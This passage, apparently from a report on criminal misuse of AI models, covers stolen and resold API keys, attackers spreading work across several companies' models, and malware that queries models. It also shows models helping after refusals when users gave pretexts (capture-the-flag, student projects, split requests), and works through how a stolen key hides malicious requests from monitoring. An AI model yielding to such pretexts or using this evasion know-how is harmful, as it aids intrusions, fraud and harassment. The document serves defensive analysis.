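Some of the users may have done nothing wrong. In one set of files, a bug hunter had listed which systems a real bounty program covered, which were off limits and what each kind of flaw paid. The model helped document more than 40 findings. Talos thought this person was probably legitimate, in which case the model was right to help. The researchers admit that they often couldn't tell whether someone worked for a client or had invented one to persuade the model. They had whole folders of evidence and more time than a model, which has to decide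 during the conversation.

Even a real record of bug-bounty payments wouldn't prove that someone is a legitimate security researcher. One extortionist in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted.

Axios reported that Biasini told companies "Don't trust model guardrails" and advised them to build their own protections. That advice suits Cisco, which sells security products and services. But the study also includes refusals that worked and a user who was probably honest, which Cisco would have had little reason to include if it only wanted to frighten customers. Talos has also complained elsewhere, in *The story behind the intelligence*, that the same guardrails block defenders.

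The Aur0ra logs provide the best outside check on the pattern. Reuters identified six of the victims from the conversations it read, and one, the American title insurer Bayou Title, also appeared on the gang's leak site. None of the six answered requests for comment, and Reuters could not determine how much the agent had contributed to each break-in.

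## Stolen and resold access to models

A cover story can get an attacker past a model's refusal, but the developer can still close the attacker's account. Some attackers reduce that risk by using someone else's account. They steal a password, a login session or an API key (a secret code that gives a program paid access to a model in the key owner's name), and the developer's systems then treat them as a paying customer.

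According to Anthropic, stolen access gives a thief loot, compute and cover. The thief can resell the access or run attacks at someone else's expense, and the developer's records attribute the activity to the key's owner. The theft weakens protections that depend on knowing who the user is, such as account histories and bans. The model's refusals stay in place, as do the classifiers, which check the text regardless of who sends it.

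### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was making forbidden images with API keys that belonged to customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the thieves systematically took keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft did not know exactly how they had obtained all of the keys. The group's users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

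Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides its members into creators who wrote the software, providers who adapted it and supplied access at various prices, and users who made the images. The group relied on stolen keys, and its software also helped users get around the service's content filters. Three of the users in the complaint do not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, so a content filter would not have flagged their requests, but they too were using access that someone else paid for.

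Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on December 19, 2024, the filing date given in Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote that the seizure would help the company gather evidence about who ran the operation and how it made money. He added that Microsoft had revoked the group's access and strengthened its own safeguards.

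In February 2025, seven months after discovering the abuse, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

Microsoft presents the group's reaction as evidence that legal action deters this kind of crime. After the court unsealed the case in January, people in the group's online channels speculated about who the defendants were, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame others. One email described a service with more than 3,500 users, a figure nobody has publicly confirmed. The lawsuit frightened people in a way that revoking a key probably wouldn't have, but their reaction doesn't show how many of them stopped.

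Microsoft does not appear to have announced a judgment or an arrest in the case. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its operations against cybercrime, reports that the company seized the domains used to sell the access and cut off the group's revenue. The list includes arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from other cases, so it would probably include any in this case.

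### A market in other people's accounts

By 2026, the security industry was calling this kind of theft "LLMjacking", after the large language models that the thieves use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Citing Google's findings, the security engineer Marc David reports in *LLMjacking* (2026) that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and that some lost $1 million in total before the access was cut off. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that thieves can run up a $100,000 bill in minutes.

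One reseller in Google's report offered unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes the service ran on stolen keys. At that price, it would take about 1,700 monthly subscriptions to cover one victim's $100,000 in charges for a single day. An honest reseller could not survive on those terms, but one using stolen keys doesn't pay for the computing, so it can profit at almost any price.

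Some buyers want stolen access to commit further crimes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security firm Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool, sold on criminal forums, that ran on stolen keys. Anthropic describes a supply chain in which thieves sell keys and login sessions to brokers, who often pass them on to fraudulent resellers. The resellers use each key or session until it runs out, then switch to another.

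People who buy discounted access to a model can have their own accounts stolen and resold. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic labels GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. If a criminal then used one of those accounts to break Anthropic's rules, the first suspect in the company's records would be the customer whose login was stolen.

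### A month on stolen keys

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, news organizations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic calls this person GTG-50029 and says the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist switched between the keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' own.

The hacktivist, working alone, got into the internal systems of at least 14 of the 42 organizations that Anthropic tracked as targets, and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data. The stolen material included political donors' details, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student application records, some of them about children. From one campaign-management platform, the hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a search service on the dark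 web where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

The hacktivist relied on stolen keys from the start, but other criminals found them while stealing something else. Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. When they found a victim's AI keys during a break-in, they switched to using those keys for their own work. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, tested the defenses of an online identity service and continued an attack on a nonprofit. One of them also used Claude to develop a shop for stolen payment cards.

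The key's owner had probably agreed to none of this, but all the activity would have appeared under the owner's account. Billing details and contact information are normally some of the best clues to a user's identity, but when a key is stolen, they lead investigators to the victim of the theft.

Stolen access only partly hides the thief, because a developer that keeps records can still see what the thief asks the model to do. Anthropic worked out the hacktivist's language, targets and methods, and concluded that one person had built the whole search service. It hasn't disclosed how it first noticed the stolen keys in either case.

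### How a large customer hides a small attacker

Account-level monitoring works best when all of an account's activity comes from one user. A thief who uses a busy company's stolen key mixes a few malicious requests with many ordinary ones, which makes the malicious ones harder to detect. The hypothetical classifier in the discussion of the 2025 campaigns flagged 1% of ordinary requests and 2% of malicious ones. At those rates, an attacker's 5,000 requests stood out easily on a private account.

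If the same 5,000 requests go through a stolen key, they still produce about 50 more flags than ordinary requests would. But the owner's requests produce flags too, and their number varies by chance. Suppose the account sends *N* requests in total, of which *m* come from the thief, and the classifier flags a fraction *q*₀ of ordinary requests and *q*₁ of malicious ones. If the flags are independent, the excess, measured in standard deviations (the usual size of the chance variation), is

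*m*(*q*₁ − *q*₀) / √(*Nq*₀(1 − *q*₀))

| Owner's requests | Thief's requests | Flags expected without a thief, for the same total | Flags expected with the thief | Excess in standard deviations | Honest accounts with as many flags by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 50 | 100 | 7.1 | Almost none |
| 95,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1.6 | About 6% |
| 995,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,050 | 0.5 | About 31% |

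The thief behaves the same way in every row. In the last row, the developer would have to investigate nearly a third of its honest large customers to have an even chance of detecting the stolen key, and it would learn little from most of them.

A developer can recover much of the lost signal by looking for changes within an account. If a key has served an English-language shopping assistant for a year and suddenly also runs a coding agent that writes in French and attacks political websites, the developer can separate the new activity from the old, which puts the 5,000 requests back in the top row. But honest customers' activity also changes when they launch products, hire people or open offices abroad. A firm that builds security tools may send requests that resemble attacks every day, so a thief using its key would be especially hard to detect.

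The owner of a stolen key can also detect the theft from the bill. A reseller serving thousands of people can run up charges too large for a finance department to overlook, but a careful spy who adds 1% to a large company's usual spending may never be noticed. Billing alarms are therefore better at catching people who steal computing power to sell than people who mainly want to hide behind someone else's account.

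### What a ban does to the wrong person

When someone misuses a model through a stolen key, banning the account cuts off the key's owner, which might be a hospital or a shop whose own service depends on the model. The thief can move to another key. Revoking the stolen key is usually better because the owner can keep the account and create a new key, although any program that used the old one will stop working until someone updates it.

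Microsoft describes an enforcement process for its Azure OpenAI Service that has a broader purpose but works reasonably well for stolen keys. When reviewers confirm abuse, the company emails the customer, who normally gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. The email warns customers who are abusing the service themselves, but it can also alert a customer to a stolen key if somebody reads it. Microsoft may suspend access if the customer doesn't fix the problem or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, and a stolen account could easily meet those conditions.

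Bans and key revocations slow an attacker more when each key is disabled sooner. If every key worked for three weeks, as one of the ShinyHunters affiliates' keys did, an attacker would need about 17 a year for uninterrupted access. If developers or owners disabled each key within a day, the attacker would need 365, and within an hour, almost 8,800. Faster detection therefore forces attackers to obtain more keys, which a higher total number of bans does not necessarily do, since a developer could ban thousands of accounts and still leave each thief with a working one.

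Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training Alibaba's own models. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. The accounts were mostly fake rather than stolen, but banning either kind is less effective when operators can quickly replace them. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one account's history could mix several organizations' work.

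### Keys that open more than an ordinary account

Stolen keys are worth more when the owner has privileges that a new customer lacks. Microsoft lets some approved customers loosen its content filters or switch off abuse monitoring. When monitoring is off, Microsoft doesn't store their prompts for review. These customers may have a good reason to ask for this, such as handling confidential data. But a thief with one of their keys would presumably get the same settings, leaving investigators with much less to review. Any program that gives trusted users more freedom has the same weakness, because once the developer has approved a user, it checks only the key.

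GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, targeted the AI industry to get better access. It had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, and in one case took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. It then broke into an AI vendor's automated system for evaluating models and stole the vendor's API keys for several AI providers. According to Anthropic, the group immediately began using the stolen keys instead of its own to keep attacking the vendor and others.

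The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, using a method that had already worked once. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those companies the group got into. The group's stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed.

Anthropic doesn't explain why. It is probably because an ordinary customer's key gives access only to the models that customer may use, so stealing more such keys would not have helped. The group needed to go through an organization with early access, such as an outside evaluator, and get past any additional controls protecting the model there. Limiting each key's permissions worked in this case even though the companies holding the keys may have been careless, but it didn't stop the group from using the released models those keys gave access to.

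The theft was also harder to clean up because the vendor held keys from several providers. Each provider had to revoke its own keys, and none could see what the group was doing with the others' models.

### Finding the thief and closing the gap

The simplest countermeasure is for developers to search public code and websites for their customers' keys and disable any they find before criminals use them. This helps with keys that customers publish by accident, but not with keys taken from inside a company's network.

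Revoking a key may also work only temporarily. In a scheme similar to GTG-50021's, Anthropic found malicious software that stayed on the victim's device. When someone reset the stolen credentials, the software collected the new ones and sent them to the attacker. The developer can't clean a customer's computer, so it has to tell the customer why it revoked the key, and the customer has to find the infection before creating a new key.

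Anthropic also looks for networks of resold accounts. In its work against companies that copy its models, it uses account metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify accounts in these networks, then tries to establish which organization is behind them. It can act against the whole group at once instead of banning accounts individually. Replacing banned accounts is less effective against this approach, because Anthropic may recognize a new account when it appears if it shares enough features with the old ones.

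When Anthropic detects signs of resale, or of use from countries it doesn't serve, it can ask the account holder to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. The check should work well against a reseller with thousands of invented customers. But a customer whose credentials were stolen can pass it, which could restore the account without removing the thief unless Anthropic also revokes those credentials. The criminal actor GTG-50020 had also built systems to defeat identity checks on exchanges and online marketplaces.

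Customers have to do much of the remaining work. Microsoft tells them to check code for keys before publishing it and not to store keys unencrypted. For services in regular use, it recommends a sign-in system that ties access to particular identities and roles, or else closely controlling who has the keys and replacing them regularly. Anthropic advises organizations to protect AI keys as seriously as the credentials for their main systems and to buy access only through authorized channels. David suggests treating the keys like credit cards.

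Spending limits would cap the loss from a stolen key, as a credit limit does for a stolen card, though they can't prevent the theft. A company that normally spends $2,000 a month has little reason to allow $100,000 in charges on a key in one day.

Lawsuits are slower than any of these measures, but they can reach the people who run a resale business, and a court can order the seizure of websites that a model developer doesn't control. Microsoft filed its suit almost five months after it discovered the abuse, too late to protect the customers whose keys the group was using that summer. It may also be hard to collect damages from defendants in several countries. The suit was useful mainly because it identified the operators and took away their website, which was harder to replace than a key.

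### Who is responsible for a leaked key?

A clause in Microsoft's customer agreement, quoted in the company's complaint, lets the customer decide who gets access and makes the customer responsible if anyone's use breaks the rules. There is a good argument for this, since Microsoft can't stop a programmer at another company from publishing a key, and a customer who bore none of the cost would have less reason to be careful.

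But the clause deals with end users, so a customer could argue that it covers employees and clients but not a thief. Microsoft's lawsuit doesn't settle that question, because the company sued the alleged thieves and treated its customers as victims. In its complaint, Microsoft also says the defendants fraudulently obtained the computing from Microsoft, but it doesn't say whether it charged the customers for it.

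Providers' decisions also affect how often keys leak and how much a leak costs. Microsoft recommends a safer sign-in method than keys for services in regular use, yet it acknowledges in its complaint that keys are the default for most Azure services. Many customers will keep the default. A provider can also see unusual activity across thousands of accounts and set low spending limits for new keys, while a small customer may have no one who checks its usage.

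US law generally limits a consumer's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, which gives card companies a strong reason to notice strange purchases quickly. If an AI company can bill a customer for a thief's use, it has less financial reason to look for unauthorized use, though it still wants to avoid angry customers and criminal activity on its service. The comparison is imperfect because many owners of API keys are large businesses that can protect themselves better than a consumer can.

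Anthropic stresses that all the stolen API keys in the ShinyHunters and GTG-50020 cases came from its customers' environments and that the attackers never compromised its own systems. This doesn't show whether Anthropic could have recognized a stolen key sooner than three weeks or a month after its first use. The company also hasn't said who paid for the computing.

Sometimes a software supplier, rather than the customer, leaks the key. The ShinyHunters affiliates took some victims' AI keys from the victims' software suppliers. A company may have followed all the usual advice and still lost its key through a supplier's mistake. The company chose the supplier and could have limited what the key could do, but the supplier was the one able to prevent the theft. It would be reasonable for the supplier to bear the cost, if their contract allows it.

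Dividing the bill would still leave out the people harmed by what the thief did with the model. The members of the political movement in the hacktivist's search service had no contract with Anthropic or the owners of the stolen keys, and had little way of knowing that either was involved. The hacktivist is the most responsible, but Anthropic has not published the person's name.

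## Operations spread over several companies' models

When criminals stole one AI vendor's keys to several companies' models, each company could see only what happened on its own service. The same problem arises when attackers open accounts with several developers, or combine a commercial model with one they run on their own computers. Google's and OpenAI's threat reports describe many such operations. Much of the activity also happens in email, on social media or inside a victim's network, where model developers usually have no records.

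### One company's part of the record

In October 2025, OpenAI described a group of Chinese-language ChatGPT accounts whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. The users had ChatGPT write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files, and asked it to help with their malware. They also researched how to use DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to collect email addresses and write a tailored message to each person automatically. OpenAI couldn't tell whether they built this system, or which model it used if they did.

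OpenAI linked the accounts to known attackers partly because the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already published research on those attackers. In at least one case, a user had registered for ChatGPT with an email address that was reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

Google can sometimes follow an operation further, because it runs an email service and owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a user who asked Gemini for sensitive credentials and email addresses. Google soon saw the same attacker send phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector.

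Google can't see what attackers who use Gemini do on other companies' models. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked group with software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts so that several people can share them. Such tools can also hide an individual user's pattern of activity from safety monitoring. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that another China-linked group used several models to write exploits, draft phishing messages and fix errors for one automated attack system.

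An attacker with several models needs only one of them to help. If three models refuse a request with probabilities *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one complies is

1 − *r*₁*r*₂*r*₃

Suppose an attacker tries each request on three models, which refuse 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. If the refusals are independent, the attacker gets help 64% of the time, compared with 10% from the strictest model alone. Real models probably refuse many of the same requests, which would bring the figure closer to the 50% that the most lenient model allows. If one of the three is an uncensored model, like the one an attacker in the Talos logs switched to, the attacker gets help every time, however strict the others are.

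Dividing the work among several companies' models also makes the attacker harder to detect, much as GTG-1002's use of many accounts did. A company can look for links among its own accounts, but companies would have to compare their records to find links across services.

### What users did after a refusal

The November 2025 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a user linked to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in an already compromised system. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The user then claimed to be playing capture the flag, the hacking contest also used as a pretext in the Talos logs, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. The user repeated this claim in later requests about phishing, exploits for particular software, and tools for controlling hacked web servers.

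Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved and passed its findings to Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. It then strengthened its classifiers and the model so that Gemini would refuse this kind of help. Google hasn't published how often the story worked before or after the change, or how often Gemini now refuses real contestants, whose identical questions Google considers benign. In May 2026, Google was still reporting attackers who assigned Gemini a false role, such as a senior security auditor, so the changes had not stopped attackers from trying pretexts.

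Gemini also refused requests from an Iranian state-backed group that was developing malware. The group's members then posed as students working on a final project or as people writing a paper on cybersecurity. They once asked for help with a script that contained the address of their control server and its encryption key, and Google used this information to disrupt the group's wider campaign. If the group had run a model on its own computers, it would not have revealed the address or the key to Google.

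Some users split tasks into smaller requests. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests for malicious programs, so the developer asked for components instead, including code for extracting passwords from browsers and for disguising programs. The developer probably assembled these elsewhere. OpenAI says the components were not inherently malicious, and that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" in the hacking cases it described. That may be accurate, but it is less reassuring because the developer still got working code.

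An operation can also continue after a model refuses to help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

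The status report included a hashtag that OpenAI's investigators found on several social media sites alongside memes attacking Takaichi. Hardly anyone had seen the posts, and the most popular meme on one art-sharing site had 108 views. The user's other reports mentioned teams that had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, another Chinese model, on their own systems. OpenAI couldn't confirm this. It learned of the campaign's launch only because the user came back to ChatGPT for help with paperwork.

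### Scams built from ordinary requests

Scammers often need less of a pretext, because much of what they want is translation and friendly conversation. One network that OpenAI traced to Cambodia in 2025 asked ChatGPT to write biographies of invented investment experts and messages in their voices. The scammers pasted in victims' replies and had the model continue the conversation.

A second Cambodian network sent text messages to US phone numbers, inviting people to join investment groups on WhatsApp. The scammers posed as the other members of a group, an expert and several enthusiastic investors, using a conversation they had written in Chinese and translated with ChatGPT in a single block. One of the text messages happened to reach an OpenAI investigator, who could then see how the scammers used the translated conversation on WhatsApp.

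In an operation OpenAI named "Date Bait", scammers very likely in Cambodia targeted young Indonesian men with social media ads for a fake dating service. The ads led to a chatbot, running on OpenAI's models, that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent people to the messaging service Telegram. There, staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing victims to complete "tasks" that required larger and larger payments, up to a final one that the scammers called "the kill".

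The scammers also ran much of the business through ChatGPT. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and wrote daily reports listing how much the scammers hoped to take from each victim. At least one user asked it for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its evidence comes mainly from the scammers' own messages, and it couldn't verify their figures.

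"False Witness", also very likely based in Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers or as the FBI's internet crime reporting center and offered to recover the money for a fee. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, but also to make fake attorney registration records and a fake New York State Bar Association membership card.

OpenAI mentions no refusals in either case. That is understandable for the translations, since a lawyer's message about a fee looks the same whether or not the lawyer is real. It is harder to explain for the membership card and the lists of "kill" values, because a filter could have recognized them as suspicious from their content alone.

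OpenAI banned the accounts, but the scams also depended on other companies for ads, websites, messaging accounts and ways to receive money. OpenAI believes that targeted advertising was an important reason "Date Bait" reached its victims. OpenAI's investigation of a Russian propaganda network provides better evidence of how much distribution matters. A user generated seven posts with one prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. A social media company that removes the larger account may therefore do more damage to such a campaign than an AI company that stops writing its posts.

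### Malware that sends requests to a model

In most of these cases a person typed the requests. Google has also found malicious programs that contact a model automatically while they run.

| Malware | Model it uses | What the model does | Status when Google described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | Rewrites the malware's code to avoid antivirus software | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen, through the model-hosting platform Hugging Face | Writes commands that collect documents and system information | Used by Russian state hackers against Ukraine |
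| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already installed on the victim's computer | Searches for passwords and keys | Used in real operations |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Writes code that downloads and runs a second malicious program | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini | Interprets an Android phone's screen and chooses where to tap | No infected apps found in Google's app store |

In June 2025, Google identified PROMPTSTEAL, the first such malware it had seen in a live operation. PROMPTFLUX was much less advanced. Its developer had switched off the function that replaced its code, and the malware couldn't yet break into a device or network.

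A model that receives one of these requests has very little information about why it was sent. Google Threat Intelligence Group concedes that HONESTCUE's built-in prompt is not malicious in itself and would probably look harmless to anyone who didn't know that malware had sent it. A classifier that reads only the prompt would have the same difficulty. The developer may do better by looking for thousands of devices that send the same unusual text.

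Malware that depends on a remote model is also vulnerable, because the company running the model can disable the key it uses. PROMPTSPY's developers prepared for this by including a way to send infected phones a new Gemini key. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen access to Hugging Face, so the account records would have pointed to someone other than the attackers. Any QUIETVAULT requests that reached an AI company would presumably have come from the victim's own account.

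Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY, and used what it learned from PROMPTFLUX to strengthen Gemini and its classifiers. These steps had no effect on PROMPTSTEAL, which didn't use a Google model.

Criminals who buy an AI tool may not know which company's model they are using. Sellers advertised a toolkit called Xanthorox as a private, self-hosted AI for making malware and phishing messages. But Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Buyers who paid for privacy were therefore sending their requests to the companies they wanted to avoid.

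### A zero-day from an unidentified model

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one let an attacker who already had a valid username and password bypass two-factor authentication, the check that follows the password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems.

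Well-known criminal groups planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. Google found it first and worked with the software's maker to disclose the flaw, which may have prevented the attack.

Google has "high confidence" that a model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit contained long explanatory comments, was formatted like a textbook example, and included an invented severity score for a flaw that nobody had yet rated. Those features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google's evidence that a model helped to find the flaw is less direct. The flaw came from the software developer's mistaken assumption about whom to trust. Conventional scanning tools often miss such errors, whereas language models are good at detecting when code contradicts its apparent purpose.

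Google doesn't believe the attackers used Gemini, but it hasn't explained why or named another model. It may have searched Gemini's records for the exploit or for conversations about the flaw. If the records were complete, finding nothing would be fairly strong evidence that the attackers didn't use Gemini, but it would not identify the model they used. Other developers would have to search their own records, and if the attackers ran a model on their own computers, there may be no company that has records of it.

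### Did attackers gain only speed?

In its October 2025 report, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that attackers had used new tactics or that its models had given them "novel offensive capabilities". The Chinese-language phishing group wrote emails with fewer language mistakes and fixed its code faster, but the techniques were already public. OpenAI reached similar conclusions about the other hacking groups in the report.

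This judgment concerned what OpenAI's models had provided, and the company couldn't see most of what the attackers did with that help. The judgment also compared the help with everything available to the public. But a model can still give a criminal a new ability by helping them use a technique that has been on the internet for years.

OpenAI's February 2026 report covers scams, propaganda and attempts to approach American officials, but not malware, so it doesn't test the company's earlier conclusion about hacking. That same month, Google said it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve breakthrough capabilities with AI. The zero-day in May was the first clear reason to doubt that OpenAI's conclusion applied to AI in general. If a model found the flaw, it gave the attackers something they could not have looked up. The zero-day doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about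 its own models in 2025.

By September, attackers were also leaving more of the work to AI. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a criminal who broke into an organization's cloud account and used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a password-theft campaign from there. The criminal supplied a simple prompt and a set of written instructions. The campaign took less than six hours and collected thousands of credentials belonging to others. But according to SiliconANGLE, Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used on real targets.

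Google changed that assessment on November 16. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that combined commercial models with models on the attackers' own machines. The system monitored widely used software for security updates, worked out which flaw each update fixed, then wrote and ran an exploit. The stolen data that investigators found came from French media, entertainment and education websites.

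Google believes no human took part at any stage of the break-ins, but people built the system and had to supply it with API keys. Mancini (*Google*, The Hill, 2026) writes that the threat level Google announced involves at least one human operator, so "fully automated" may apply only to what happened after someone started the system.

The attacks exploited flaws that owners had not yet fixed, but faster and on a larger scale. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said they did not use "groundbreaking methods". OpenAI's 2025 description of old methods carried out more quickly still fits, but the extra speed has become more dangerous.

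A simple model shows why. Suppose a company installs updates every 30 days, and a security update can appear at any time in that cycle. If attackers need *d* days to turn the update into an exploit, the company's average exposure in days is

(30 − *d*)² / 60

When *d* falls from 14 days to one, the company's average exposure rises from about four days to about 14. Attackers then have more than three times as long to break in, even without a new technique.

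Evidence of the wider effect is less clear. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may have caused much of the rise, but better detection would also increase the count. Many AI-written exploits also fail. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most didn't work.

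### How findings travel between companies

The most routine form of sharing is passing on indicators, such as the email addresses and servers an attacker uses. OpenAI did this in all three hacking cases in its October 2025 report. Another company can check the indicators against its own accounts without seeing anyone's conversations. They become less useful once the attacker changes addresses or servers.

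Companies also send each other leads. OpenAI began investigating one propaganda operation, probably run from Russia, after a tip from Meta. OpenAI could see a user writing articles about African politics and receiving edits in Russian from a manager. Meta could see the Facebook pages that published some of the material while posing as African news outlets. OpenAI banned the account and Meta banned the pages. The user had also worked with images that seemed to come from Gemini, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it told Google.

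Public reports can reach companies that nobody thought to contact. In 2025, OpenAI read Anthropic's report on a propaganda operation on Claude and realized that the people behind it were linked to an operation it had disrupted on ChatGPT the year before. Without the report, the companies might not have known that the same operators had used both models. Anthropic had already stopped the operation by then, so the discovery did more to help OpenAI understand the group than to protect anyone from that campaign.

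Some evidence suggests that publicity changes what attackers do. OpenAI quotes VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, as finding that a Russian operation's use of AI-generated images "has fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published reports on it. But the operators had also lost accounts, which may explain part of the fall. They later returned to ChatGPT to write scripts for short videos and prompts apparently intended for other companies' video generators, so the reports may have pushed them from images to video.

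Attackers can also learn from publicity what to hide. After people online began to treat long dashes as a sign of AI writing, several groups asked ChatGPT to leave them out or removed them before publishing. Companies therefore have a reason to share some indicators privately, even though this leaves smaller firms and outside researchers without them.

Even a well-informed company can act only on its own service. After OpenAI banned a Chinese propaganda network that targeted the Philippines, part of the network kept posting on X, where a Philippine news site found it independently. When WhatsApp closed one Cambodian network's fake investment groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups.

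Much of the sharing remains private. OpenAI names Meta as a source of information, but it doesn't identify the partners that received its indicators in the hacking cases or say whether they found matching accounts. It may have good reasons, such as protecting investigations and customers' data. But outsiders don't know how often or how quickly a warning leads to a ban, so they can't tell how much the sharing protects people.

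Sharing account indicators between developers also doesn't help when attackers run a model themselves. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that a suspected China-linked group ran models inside cloud systems it had broken into. This gave the group its victims' computing power and reduced the chance of outside monitoring. The victim or the cloud provider is then better placed than the model's developer to notice the activity.

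## From banned accounts to better detection

A case study shows how one attacker got past the safeguards, but developers deciding what to build next also need to know what many attackers have in common. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein all work for Anthropic, which used the findings to change its safeguards. The company's September 2026 misuse report gave outsiders their first chance to look for signs that the changes had helped.

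### How Anthropic scored the accounts

The researchers chose these accounts from a larger group that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse during the year, keeping the ones they knew enough about. They summarized each account's activity and extracted the attack techniques from the summaries. They then matched the techniques to ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. The catalog groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are goals such as stealing passwords or avoiding detection. The accounts produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

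That is about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques. The observations therefore probably record whether an account used a technique, but little about how often. An account that requested one malicious program could look much the same as one that requested a hundred.

A shared catalog lets other organizations compare the results with their own. The telecommunications company Verizon used 11 months of the data in its yearly report on data breaches. According to TechTarget, fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions in that report involved uncommon techniques, which fits critics' complaint that the attackers in the GTG-1002 report used old methods.

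The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts.

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, intelligence about the user, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model that can give the help requested, and an interface that can automate the work |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible harm from the AI's part in the operation |

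Claude graded each user's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. Classifiers and human investigators supplied the judgments about impact.

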